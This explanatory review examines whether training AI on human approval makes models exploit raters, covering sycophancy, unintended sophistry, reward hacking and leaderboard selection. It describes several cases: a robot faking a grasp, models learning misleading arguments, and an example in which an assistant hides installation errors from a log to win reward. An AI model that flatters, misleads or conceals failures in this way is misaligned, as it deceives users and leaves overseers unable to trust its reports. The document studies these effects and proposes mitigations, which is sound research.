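# Can persuasive or flattering AI output exploit human raters and users? The evidence

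## How human approval trains AI models, and what exploiting it would mean

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, programs that learn to write by predicting the next fragment of text in an enormous body of human writing. This first stage, pretraining, gives a model fluency and knowledge but does not make it a good assistant. Developers therefore train it further on human approval. People indicate which of its outputs they like, and the training makes outputs of that kind more common. Approval here means any favourable judgement, whether a rating, a choice between two answers, a thumbs-up or a verdict of "correct". The method works because approval depends partly on quality. But people can also approve of an answer because it sounds right or pleases them, and a model trained on approval may come to produce more answers of that kind.

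### From comparisons to a trained model

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), whose modern form comes from work on video games and simulated robots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which showed the better behaviour. The average answer took three to five seconds. The researchers trained a second program to predict these choices, then trained the agent to maximise the predicted approval. Using a predictor saves labour because an agent needs hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and people gave feedback on less than 1% of it.

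At OpenAI, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the idea to GPT-3, a language model that had so far only learned to continue text. Their procedure had three steps:

1. About 40 contractors, whom OpenAI had picked with a screening test, wrote examples of good answers, and GPT-3 trained to imitate them. This is supervised fine-tuning.
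2. The contractors ranked between four and nine outputs for the same prompt. From these rankings, known as preference data, a reward model learned to give any answer a single number, higher for answers that the contractors would probably prefer.
3. The language model wrote answers to new prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely.

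If the second step gives two answers to the same prompt the rewards r(A) and r(B), the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Equal rewards give 50%, a one-point lead gives about 73%, and a two-point lead about 88%. Training sets the rewards so that these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. The formula does not include whether an answer is true, so if raters choose a confidently argued wrong answer over a hesitant right one 73 times in 100, a reward model that fits them well gives the wrong answer a reward about one point higher.

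In the third step, Ouyang and colleagues also subtracted from the reward a penalty that grows as the model's outputs drift from those of the fine-tuned model it started as. The penalty limits optimisation pressure, meaning how hard training pushes the model towards high reward. It is there because a reward model is only an approximation, and enough pressure will push the model towards outputs that the reward model scores wrongly. Reward hacking is when a model scores well on such outputs without doing what the designers wanted the reward to measure.

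Training on human approval can still improve a model. Contractors preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was over 100 times larger. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the trained models gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. Evidence of exploitation therefore has to show that approval and quality diverge, not just that approval shapes models. The two can diverge, since the contractors agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons.

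### Clicks, votes and leaderboards

Approval now comes from users as well as paid contractors. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, safety and whether users like the answers among the signals used in its reinforcement learning. The company also gives a candidate model to a small share of users before release and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It published this account after withdrawing a ChatGPT update that used such clicks as an extra reward and turned out to be noticeably sycophantic.

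Users give chatbots many feedback clicks in total, but few answers receive one. At Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict which chatbot messages would receive a heart emoji. Users gave hearts to about 0.1% of messages, mostly in companionable chat, recommendations and personal writing, and often to end a conversation. The reward model was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones. In *CharacterFlywheel*, a later Meta project, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) used the preferences of trained annotators as the main reward for the company's social chatbots and treated user behaviour as a noisy supplement.

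Public comparison sites are another channel for human approval. On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models side by side, and votes for one, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. It had collected more than 82 million votes by mid-2026, according to Arena's *$100M in eight months*. The votes feed a leaderboard that developers care a great deal about.

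Voter approval on Arena can shape a product without any training, because a developer can submit several versions of a model and release the one voters like best. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, counted 27 private versions that Meta tested on the site before it released Llama 4. Picking the top scorer from a large batch inflates the score even when the versions are equally good, because some get lucky. When the versions differ, it also favours whatever voters reward. Several of these researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, but the practice is not in dispute. Under its policy page *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, updated in April 2026, Arena lets developers test multiple unreleased variants anonymously, sends them the results privately, and shares conversation data to help them improve their models.

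### Right, judged right, and predicted to be judged right

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that helps separate three easily confused quantities. A person receives a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), a question about it, and two possible answers. A language model has chosen one answer and written an argument for it. The person has three minutes to decide which answer is correct, too little time to read the whole passage carefully. Suppose the model has chosen the wrong answer and supports it with a quotation that sounds decisive but comes from an unrelated scene.

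Whether the answer is right is a fact about the passage. In this dataset, three to five readers with no time limit settled it. What the person concludes after three minutes is a separate matter, and in the example they conclude that the answer is right. The reward model's score is separate again: it is a guess, learned from earlier judgements, at how much people will approve. Training acts on the score alone. The quantities can agree or diverge in several ways:

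| The model's answer | The person's verdict | The reward model's score | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, with a sound argument | Correct | High | Training reinforces a good answer |
| Wrong, with an argument that is plainly nonsense | Incorrect | High | Training reinforces an error that people would catch |
| Wrong, with a convincing argument | Correct | High | Training reinforces an error that people miss |
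| Right, but badly explained | Incorrect | Low | Training discourages a true answer |

Most early examples of reward hacking belong in the second row. They are a nuisance, but anyone who looks at the output can reject it. The third row is the subject here. Wen and colleagues point out that it is also harder to reach, since the model never trains directly on the person's verdict, so a trick that raises the reward model's score must also work on real people. There is reason to expect that some tricks will, because the reward model learned from human judgements and can pick up their weaknesses.

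A rise in approval alone doesn't show that the third row applies, because approval also rises when answers improve. Wen and colleagues therefore report the false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that people judge to be correct, on questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF. If that rate goes up, the wrong answers have become more convincing. Wen and colleagues call this unintended sophistry when the developers did not aim for it.

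The measure requires an answer key. Many questions people ask a chatbot, such as whether to leave a job or who was at fault in a quarrel, don't have one, so researchers have to use weaker substitutes, like the verdict of outside judges or the choices people make afterwards.

### Exploitation as an effect

Exploitation here means that training or selection on approval strengthens a feature of a model's outputs that wins approval but leaves people with worse judgements, beliefs or decisions. The term describes the effect on people, so the model need not intend anything or represent human weaknesses. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring outputs more likely, so if misplaced quotations score well, they become more common.

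The definition excludes clear writing, which also wins approval but helps readers check an argument. It excludes a friendly tone that people enjoy but that does not change their conclusions. It also excludes experiments in which researchers instruct a model to argue for a falsehood, because these show how far people can be swayed but not whether training on approval would have produced the argument.

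To establish exploitation in full, evidence has to connect four links:

1. People favour some feature of outputs apart from quality. In the reading example, they approve more often when an answer comes with a quotation, whether or not the quotation is relevant. To show this, a researcher has to hold quality constant or adjust for it.
2. Training or selection on approval increases that feature. This calls for a comparison of the same model before and after, or with and without the approval signal.
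3. People's judgements, beliefs or decisions become worse as a result. They accept more wrong answers, for instance, or grow more certain of something false.
4. They do not notice or correct this. A reader who later checks the passage and throws the answer out has lost a few minutes and little else.

Very few studies test all four. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) provides evidence on the first, finding that agreement with a user's views is among the features that best predict human preference. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a formal model of the second. An experiment in which people read flattering text and become somewhat less accurate provides evidence on the third, but doesn't show whether any training process would have generated the text.

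The fourth link gets the least attention, and people's standards do change. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied about 1.26 million blind Chatbot Arena votes on pairs of models whose versions never changed. Among fourteen pairs that voters saw often in both 2023 and 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. This rise only weakly supports the idea that users learn to see through weak answers. In 2024, when most of the votes came in, the stronger model's share of the decisive votes did not change, so voters were rejecting more answers without changing which they preferred. The vote log also contains no text, so nobody can tell from it whether voters became harder to flatter or expected more.

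### Raters and users

A rater is someone a developer or researcher pays to judge outputs. A user is someone who uses the model for their own purposes and may or may not leave feedback. Both supply approval, but a finding about one may not apply to the other.

Raters and users have different aims. Raters follow written guidelines to judge answers to other people's questions, while users know what they wanted and follow no guidelines. Ouyang and colleagues told their raters to infer what the writer of each prompt wanted, but acknowledged that raters could get this wrong because they had not written most of the prompts. Raters were also told to put helpfulness first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

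Neither raters nor users have a consistent advantage in time, stakes or knowledge, either. Wen and colleagues gave their raters three minutes per reading question and paid $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. Users have no time limit, so they could spend an afternoon checking an answer or only glance at it. They also live with the consequences, which sometimes correct them quickly, as when code does not run, and sometimes take years to appear, if they appear at all. A developer can hire raters who know the subject, whereas people often ask a chatbot about something because they don't know it. But users know far more about their own lives than any rater does.

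Results from raters may not transfer to users, as flattery shows. When a chatbot tells a user that their business plan is brilliant, the user receives the compliment. A rater who reads the same exchange sees praise for a stranger and may find it cloying. An experiment on raters could therefore find no preference for flattery even if users rewarded it heavily with thumbs-up clicks. Such an experiment could also overstate how well the misplaced quotation works on users, because a rater with three minutes may miss it and a user who has read the book may not. Arena's voters are unpaid and write their own prompts, as users do, but many presumably visit to compare models and have no stake in the answer.

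### Early warnings

The concern is as old as the method. When OpenAI announced the work on video clips in *Learning from human preferences* (June 2017), it warned that the algorithm was only as good as the evaluator's sense of which behaviours "look correct". In one example, people judged videos of a simulated robot trying to grasp an object. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it, and the evaluators approved because they could not judge depth from the picture. OpenAI fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene as depth cues.

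The case is an anecdote about one task, with no count of how often it happened. It does show the first three links: evaluators favoured a certain look, training produced more of it, and their verdicts became wrong. The fourth link did not occur because the researchers noticed the problem, which was easy to check in a simulation. Evaluators have nothing like the white lines to help them spot a misplaced quotation in a long passage or a subtly wrong piece of advice.

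For some years, this worry about language models was mostly theoretical. In a 2021 essay, the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra used "sycophants" for hypothetical advanced systems that pursue their overseers' apparent satisfaction over what the overseers actually want. The first systematic measurements came in 2022, when Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic published *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*. They gave models of different sizes a description of a user with a particular view, along with questions on which people disagree, in areas such as politics and philosophy. Larger models tended to give the answer the user favoured. This is sycophancy, which means fitting an answer to what the user believes or wants to hear, at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement.

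In that report, the large models already agreed with users after pretraining, and RLHF neither added to this tendency nor removed it, as Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. So the report doesn't quite show that RLHF makes models sycophantic, though people often cite it as proof. Later studies disagreed about whether pretrained models are sycophantic before any further training.

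Yao and colleagues trace part of the conflict to a mixture of two behaviours, which they measured separately in 13 versions of openly available models, from pretraining to release. The first is deferring to a claim in the prompt, such as "I think the answer is B". Every pretrained model did this, and deferred more to a professor than to an unreliable source. The second is dropping an answer when the user objects without giving a reason. Pretrained models largely kept their answers, but every version with further training dropped its answers more often than the pretrained model it came from.

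This makes the second link harder to establish. A chatbot may have learned to agree with its user during pretraining, which does not involve human approval. The readiness to back down was also present in versions that had been through only supervised fine-tuning, before any training on preferences. A difference between a pretrained model and a finished chatbot therefore does not by itself show that human approval caused it.

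## When training on approval increases agreement with false beliefs: the mathematics

A mathematical model can isolate the effect of human approval by leaving out everything else that separates a pretrained model from a finished chatbot. Itai Shapira, Gerdus Benadè and Ariel Procaccia built one in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. Their model covers prompts in which the user states or implies something false. For example, a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat and adds, "I think the answer is Yes". In the model's simplest form, every answer either agrees with the false belief or corrects it. A language model's sycophancy is the probability that it agrees, averaged over such prompts.

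### How training shifts the balance of answers

For each prompt, Shapira and colleagues express the goal of RLHF, a high reward with limited drift, as maximising

average reward − (1/β) × KL divergence from the starting model

The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far the probabilities of the model's answers have moved, and is zero if nothing has changed. The number β is the optimisation pressure. When β is small, drifting is expensive and the model stays close to where it began. The ideal solution has a simple form:

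new probability of an answer = old probability × e^(β × reward) / Z

Here Z is the average of e^(β × reward) over the starting model's answers, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Each answer's new probability is therefore its old probability multiplied by a weight that grows exponentially with its reward.

Suppose raters choose an answer that agrees with a false belief over one that corrects it 60% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, which links rewards to choices, the agreeing answer's reward is then higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Only differences in reward matter, so we can set the correcting answer's reward to 0, which gives it a weight of 1. The agreeing answer then has a weight of e^(0.41β), or 1.5^β.

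Another starting model agrees with the false belief 40% of the time. At β = 1, multiplying each starting probability by its weight gives 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6 for agreement and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for correction, so the trained model agrees 50% of the time. At β = 3, the weight on agreement is about 3.4, the products are 1.35 and 0.6, and the trained model agrees 69% of the time. The table adds two other starting models and a much higher pressure.

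| Pressure (β) | Weight on agreement | Starts at 40% agreement | Starts at 1% | Starts at 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 40% | 1% | 0% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 50% | 1.5% | 0% |
| 3 | 3.4 | 69% | 3.3% | 0% |
| 10 | 58 | 97% | 37% | 0% |

At β = 3, the model that started at 40% already agrees more often than the raters chose agreement. Training moves probability towards whichever response has the higher reward instead of copying the raters' 60–40 split, so enough pressure turns a mild preference among raters into near-uniform behaviour in the model. A model that never agrees stays at zero, because zero times any weight is zero, but one that agrees 1% of the time will keep agreeing rarely only if the pressure is modest.

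The general result does not require all agreeing answers to have the same reward. Shapira and colleagues prove that the change in the rate of agreement equals the covariance between agreement and the weight e^(β × reward), divided by Z. The covariance is positive when agreeing answers tend to have higher weights than correcting ones, and they calculate it over the answers of the starting model. With only two kinds of answer, the change comes to

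p × (1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

where p is the starting rate of agreement, m₁ is the average weight among agreeing answers and m₀ is the average weight among correcting ones. In the example at β = 1, this is 0.4 × 0.6 × (1.5 − 1) / 1.2 = 0.10, the rise from 40% to 50%. The direction depends only on whether m₁ is larger than m₀. The factor p × (1 − p) is zero for a model that never agrees, so training has nothing to amplify.

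Because p is the rate of agreement after the model has read the user's claim, a model that knows the right answer can still lack this protection. Yao and colleagues sorted questions by how strongly a model preferred the right answer before anyone challenged it. When a user then objected and named another answer, most models that had gone through further training abandoned strongly preferred answers about as often as weakly preferred ones.

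### Weak pressure, strong pressure and picking the best of several answers

When β is small, the weight e^(β × reward) is close to 1 + β × reward, so the condition reduces to a comparison of averages. If agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones, a small enough amount of training increases agreement. Researchers can check this mean-gap condition by scoring a sample of answers.

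Under strong pressure, comparing average rewards can give the wrong prediction, because the exponential puts most of the weight on the few best-scoring answers. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which the direction reverses. For example, suppose every agreeing answer has a reward of 1, while nine in ten corrections have a reward of 0 and the tenth, which is unusually good, has a reward of 5. Agreement has the higher average, 1 against 0.5, and training increases it at β = 0.2. At β = 0.5 training reduces it, because the exponential now gives the excellent corrections much more weight. Conversely, a few flattering answers with very high rewards could make training increase agreement even when corrections have the higher average.

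Developers can also use a reward model without further training, by drawing N answers from the starting model and returning the one with the highest reward. With this method, known as best-of-N, the rate of agreement changes by N times the covariance between agreement and U^(N−1), where U is the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than a given answer. The change therefore depends on how the answers rank, not on how far apart their rewards are. If every agreeing answer outscores every correcting one, the method returns an agreeing answer whenever the batch contains one. If the starting model agrees 40% of the time, the returned answer would agree 64% of the time with two draws, 87% with four and 98% with eight. In this simplified case, the result is the same whether raters preferred agreement by 51 to 49 or by 99 to 1. In practice, some correcting answers outscore some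 agreeing ones, so agreement would rise more slowly.

### How the raters' leaning enters the reward

Shapira and colleagues trace any higher reward for agreement to comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one, the only direct evidence of which kind should score higher. For each pair, they take the log-odds that raters choose the agreeing answer, which are zero for an even split and 0.41 for a 60–40 split in its favor. If the raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry formula and the reward model has unlimited data, the average of these log-odds equals the gap in average reward between the two kinds of answer.

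The average log-odds can be negative even when agreeing answers win most comparisons. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers are plausible and beat a correction 60% of the time, while the tenth is so absurd that it wins only 1% of the time. Raters then choose agreement in about 54% of comparisons, but the gap is −0.09, because log-odds weight a lopsided loss much more heavily than a narrow win. Very weak training would slightly reduce agreement, but once β passes about 0.1, training would increase it by removing the absurd answers and making the plausible ones more common. How often raters pick the agreeing answer is therefore not enough to predict the effect of training.

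Raters' choices may also not fit the formula, for instance if raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Shapira and colleagues give a four-answer example in which the raters' log-odds favour agreement by 0.32 on average, while the fitted reward slightly favours the opposite. They prove that this reversal cannot happen if the raters' average preference for agreement is large relative to the reward model's errors. For a preference of 0.41, with all the probabilities between 10% and 90%, an average error below about 3.6 percentage points is enough to rule out a reversal.

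This bias favours whatever the user believes, so it can favour both sides of the same issue. A reward model could give high scores for agreeing with a user who calls climate change a hoax and for agreeing with another who exaggerates its severity. Collecting prompts from people on all sides would not remove this bias.

Studies of preference data find that people favour agreement, and Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons. A rater may find the agreeing answer kinder or more supportive without sharing the belief, or may share the user's mistake and mark the correction as wrong. They conjecture, but did not test, that the second case is more common when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answer, and that such feedback therefore produces more sycophantic models. If they are right, thumbs-up clicks from users would be riskier training material than ratings from paid raters, who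 mostly judge answers to other people's prompts.

### A penalty that cancels the gap

A penalty derived from the same algebra would prevent this increase. Among all models that agree with false beliefs no more often than the starting model did, exactly one is closest, in KL divergence, to what ordinary RLHF would have produced. Shapira and colleagues prove that developers would obtain this model by subtracting a fixed amount from the reward of every agreeing answer to a prompt with a false belief. The amount is ln(m₁/m₀)/β, or zero if that is negative. In the worked example it is 0.41 at every β, which cancels the raters' bias towards agreement and keeps the model at 40% agreement. Agreement does not fall below 40% because the penalty is meant only to prevent an increase. The penalty does not change how agreeing answers rank against each other, or how the other answers do, so training can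 still favour clear corrections over muddled ones.

Calculating a separate penalty for each prompt would be impractical, so the paper also derives a single penalty for all false-belief prompts. This stops agreement from rising on average but may let it rise on some prompts. Both versions need a program to detect agreement, which is often implicit or conveyed by what an answer leaves out. Training against an imperfect detector can produce answers that endorse the false belief in ways the detector misses. Developers would also have to know which beliefs are false, because applying the penalty to every prompt would discourage the model from agreeing with users who are right.

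Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, tested a cruder version. They trained a simple classifier to detect signs of sycophancy in a reward model's internal activity, and subtracted its score from the reward. A language model gave feedback on 300 poems after the user said they really liked or really disliked the poem. For each request, they drew up to 32 responses and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of draws grew, the feedback depended more on the user's opinion under the ordinary reward and less under the penalised one.

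That is good evidence that a penalty can reduce sycophancy. It is weaker evidence for the minimal penalty that Shapira and colleagues propose, because a poem has no correct verdict and the classifier's score counted for every prompt. Neither team measured how much of RLHF's other benefits such a penalty preserves.

### How often reward models favour agreement

Algebra gives the direction of the change once the rewards are known, but how often real rewards favour agreement has to be measured. Shapira and colleagues measured this using questions from three public collections: TruthfulQA, TriviaQA (general trivia) and AQuA (mathematical word problems). They added either a user's tentative guess to the question or, after a first answer, the challenge "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"

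For each prompt, a language model wrote 128 answers, 64 when instructed to support the user and 64 when instructed to put accuracy first. Three public reward models trained on human comparisons, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, then scored the answers.

Agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts. This share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher for the "Are you sure?" challenge. On the other 60–70%, correcting answers had the higher average reward, so weak training on the reward would make a model less sycophantic on those prompts.

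Several things could distort these shares. The instruction to support the user probably also made the answers warmer and more assertive, and the researchers did not adjust for tone or length. Some prompts also contain no clear falsehood. One printed example asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue, and in one of the listed templates the user guesses correctly.

The lean towards agreement might come from the reward model rather than the raters. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating? (2026)* presents evidence that language models also shift towards wrong answers attributed to sources other than the user, especially sources that seem reliable. Reward models are built from language models, so one could score agreement highly because it treats the user's guess as evidence, whatever the raters preferred.

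Other measurements vary much more. In *One Bias After Another (2026)*, five reward models scored short answers with and without a wrong suggestion from the user. When a model had scored the right answer higher without the suggestion, adding it reversed that preference in 12% to 87% of cases, depending on the model and the dataset. One model's rate ranged from 12% on one set of questions to 51% on school mathematics. These figures count reversals on short answers, whereas Shapira and colleagues compared averages over many longer ones, so the two sets are not directly comparable. Still, a developer could not safely assume that its own reward model falls in the 30–40% range.

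Shapira and colleagues also checked whether the gap predicts what a model does. They applied best-of-N selection to a different language model, which had no instruction to agree or correct. As N grew, the share of agreeing answers rose on prompts where the reward had favoured agreement and fell on the others. The test was not fully independent, because the same reward model sorted the prompts and picked the answers. But it does show that a gap measured on staged answers carries over to answers a model writes without being told to agree or correct.

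They then compared that language model with a version trained further with reinforcement learning, which was more sycophantic over the full set of prompts. This comparison is cleaner than one between a pretrained model and a chatbot because the two models share a starting point, though it involves only one pair. Sycophancy can rise overall even if the reward is higher for correction on most prompts. This can happen when agreement earns a much higher reward on a minority of prompts, where the starting model sometimes agrees and sometimes corrects, and correction earns only a slightly higher reward on the rest.

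The theory does not determine how large the effect is. In the worked example, agreement ends up anywhere from 40% to nearly 100%, depending on β. The proofs also assume unlimited comparisons and perfect optimisation, while real developers have limited data and stop well short of the ideal solution. Measuring the actual effect requires experiments that train models on approval.

### Raters who see only part of the work

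The raters in this analysis see everything they judge, and may prefer agreement even when they know the user is wrong. A different problem arises when raters judge sensibly but see only part of what a system did. A person who asks a chatbot to search the web, for example, may click thumbs-up without seeing the pages it read. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what RLHF does in such cases.

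In their model, a rater looks at the visible evidence, forms a belief about what happened, and tends to prefer whatever has the higher expected value under that belief. A reward learned from such choices measures how good the behaviour looks, so RLHF maximises apparent value. Apparent value differs from true value when raters overestimate or underestimate what the system achieved. Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparison with the behaviour that is truly best:

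- **Deceptive inflation:** the system looks better than the best behaviour would, and raters overestimate it more.
- **Overjustification:** raters underestimate the system less, but it achieves less. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting documenting last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next steps.

They prove that if RLHF settles on behaviour that is not truly best, and the truly best behaviour does not look best to the raters, at least one of these failures must occur. The learned behaviour looks better than the best behaviour but is worse, so apparent value minus true value must be higher for the learned behaviour. This requires more overestimation or less underestimation. The proof assumes that the same events always leave the same visible evidence.

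In one of their examples, an assistant installs graphics drivers and then tries to install CUDA, a toolkit for programming graphics chips. The rater sees only a log, and the assistant can use a command that keeps error messages out of it. Installing the drivers alone scores 1 point, and installing both scores 11. If CUDA fails and the log shows the error, the total is −4. Suppose hiding the error subtracts another 5 points, for a total of −9.

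If the log mentions only the drivers, the assistant may have stopped there, or it may have tried CUDA, failed and hidden the error. A rater who puts the chance of a hidden failure at 40% values this log at 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−9) = −3. An honest failure gets −4, so hiding errors earns more reward. When the installation succeeds, the log looks the same either way, so the assistant loses nothing by always using the command that hides errors. Honest reporting earns more only if the rater thinks a hidden failure is more likely than not. If a hidden failure scores r points lower than an honest one, the rater must put the chance of a hidden failure above 5/(5 + r) for honest reporting to earn more.

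Suspicion on the rater's part does not solve the problem in general, as another of the paper's examples shows. The assistant can install the NumPy package, whose installer prints nothing when it succeeds. It can also turn on a long log that proves the success, but the rater dislikes reading it. Suppose the installation works half the time, a success is worth five points, and the long log subtracts one. If the rater sees a silent log and thinks the chance of a successful installation is above 30%, RLHF selects an assistant that skips the installation and still gets the credit. Below 30%, it selects one that always produces the long log. The rater actually wants a quiet installation, but RLHF does not favor it at any level of trust.

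Lang and colleagues ran both examples with simulated raters. Behaviour switched exactly where the theory predicted in the CUDA example, and in all but four of the tested settings in the NumPy example. The simulations confirm the algebra, but the researchers chose how suspicious and trusting the raters were. A rater who knew exactly how often the assistant hides failures, and who reasoned perfectly, would be right on average, and the difference between apparent and true value would vanish. Lang and colleagues regard such a rater as unrealistic and note that real people do not calculate expected values as the model requires.

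If developers knew what raters believed, they could account for those beliefs when interpreting the feedback. In four simulated settings, ordinary RLHF never found the best behaviour, while a version that accounted for the raters' limited view found it in three, once by luck. In the remaining setting, the raters' choices were compatible with several sets of values, so no method could have identified their actual values from the feedback alone.

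The corrected version needs a rater's probability for every possible sequence of events, which nobody could write down for a real person. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, replace these probabilities with beliefs about a limited set of features, such as whether a robot is holding an object. If developers knew that raters had mistaken the simulated hand's apparent grasp for a real one, they could credit the approval to real grasping and train for that instead. Lang and Forré prove that this method recovers a rater's values when the rater's beliefs vary enough across observations to separate the features. They suggest using large AI models to help represent raters' beliefs, but have not yet tested the idea on people.

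## What people reward when they compare answers

Whether training on approval makes a model agree with false beliefs depends largely on which answers people choose. Preference data record those choices but not the reasons for them, so researchers look for features that winning answers share, such as length, a confident tone or agreement with the user. They then have to work out whether people chose the answers for those features or because the answers were better.

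### Features that predict a choice

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, researchers at Anthropic studied 15,000 pairs of answers from hh-rlhf, the company's public dataset of crowdworkers' choices. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's views. The researchers then fitted a logistic regression, which predicts the crowdworker's choice from a weighted sum of these features. It correctly predicted 71.3% of choices on pairs not used to fit it, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

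With everything else equal, no single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's views was consistently among the strongest features, though an authoritative tone was stronger in some versions of the analysis. Truthfulness also helped an answer win. A six-point effect means an answer wins 56% of the time instead of 50%. Under strong optimisation pressure (β = 10), an effect of that size would raise a model's rate of agreement from 40% to 88%.

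"Everything else" covers only the listed features, as GPT-4 labelled them. If the agreeing answer was also more accurate but GPT-4's labels missed this, the regression would attribute the difference to agreement. The agreement feature also combined the user's beliefs, biases and preferences, so an answer could score on it by respecting a harmless preference.

The researchers also set up comparisons in which agreement was definitely wrong. They collected 266 misconceptions and had a language model write two paragraphs about each, one meant to deceive readers into believing it and one refuting it. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the deceptive paragraph above a bare correction, such as "I don't think that's right", 95% of the time. It usually scored a refutation that gave reasons above the deceptive paragraph, but at the hardest of eight difficulty levels it scored the deceptive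 paragraph higher 45% of the time.

Five crowdworkers, told not to look anything up, then compared each deceptive paragraph with the reasoned refutation. They tended to choose the refutation, but less reliably on harder misconceptions. None of them had stated the misconception themselves, so their errors show the effect of a persuasive argument rather than of flattering agreement.

The test favoured the falsehoods, because the researchers picked each deceptive paragraph as the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts and did not select the refutations this way. It therefore shows what raters might accept from a very persuasive sycophantic model, but is little evidence of how often ordinary wrong answers win. The 95% figure is the weakest evidence, since a full paragraph has many advantages over a one-line correction besides agreeing with the user.

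### Confident wording and missed errors

Raters may also approve of a wrong answer because they don't spot the mistake. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowdworkers rate outputs from 1 to 5 and another group mark specific errors in the same outputs. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the rating most. Factual errors lowered it much less, even when the second group had noticed them.

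In a second experiment, the researchers used hidden instructions to have the language models write either assertively or cautiously. Crowdworkers again marked errors, this time after being told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, and the researchers carefully checked a subset themselves. The table shows the share of outputs, excluding refusals, in which each group found a factual error.

| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
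|---|---|---|
| Write cautiously | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about style | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Write assertively | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers found the fewest errors in assertive outputs, where the researchers found the most. The researchers checked 300 outputs across five styles, or roughly 60 per style, so the rise from 12.5% to 24.6% rests on a handful of cases. Cautious outputs were also shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. The gap between the researchers' and crowdworkers' error rates, about 22 points for assertive outputs and 5 for cautious ones, is better evidence because both groups judged outputs written under the same instruction. However, the researchers knew what they were testing and acknowledge that their labels are not strictly unbiased.

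A general impression of an answer also seems to affect how people judge its details. In the first experiment, Hosking and colleagues included some answers to a different question. Crowdworkers rightly marked these as irrelevant but also reported more factual errors in them, although they were told to judge the facts regardless of the question. Similarly, a confident tone might make people less suspicious by giving a good impression.

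### Length and formatting

People often prefer longer answers. Hosking and colleagues found that ratings rose with length until repetition became a problem. Preferring a longer answer is reasonable when the extra text contains an example, a reason or a necessary warning, but it is a bias when the extra text only makes the answer look thorough.

In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), a small study at the University of Aveiro in Portugal, three academics evaluated answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Le Chat over three rounds. Two other academics looked for patterns in their judgements. The evaluators tended to treat dense text and a large number of references as signs of quality, often without checking whether the references were relevant or existed. In one case, Gemini correctly said that a supposed UNESCO charter did not exist, then gave a speculative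 list of changes that UNESCO had made in the area. None of the evaluators objected to the list.

These observations suggest a mechanism but can't show how strong it is. The team did not vary length or references while keeping the content fixed, and it changed the questions and the rating forms between rounds. Three evaluators are also too few to say much about raters in general.

Chatbot Arena has enough votes to estimate the size of the effect. Its ordinary ranking gives each model a strength, and the difference between two strengths predicts how often one model beats the other. In 2024 the site's operators added style to the calculation, as LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains:

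log-odds that A beats B = strength of A − strength of B + w × length difference + similar terms for formatting

The length difference is the gap in length between the two answers, divided by their combined length. A gap of 20 tokens therefore counts as 0.02 when the answers are 520 and 500 tokens long, but as 0.33 when they are 40 and 20. The formatting terms count headings, lists and bold passages, and the calculation puts all these differences on a common scale.

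A hypothetical pair of equally good models, one of which usually writes more, shows how this separates style from content. They split the votes evenly when their answers are the same length, but the wordier model wins 56% of the votes when its answer is much longer. An ordinary ranking would put the wordier model ahead. Because that model's advantage varies with length, the regression attributes it to length and gives the two models equal strength.

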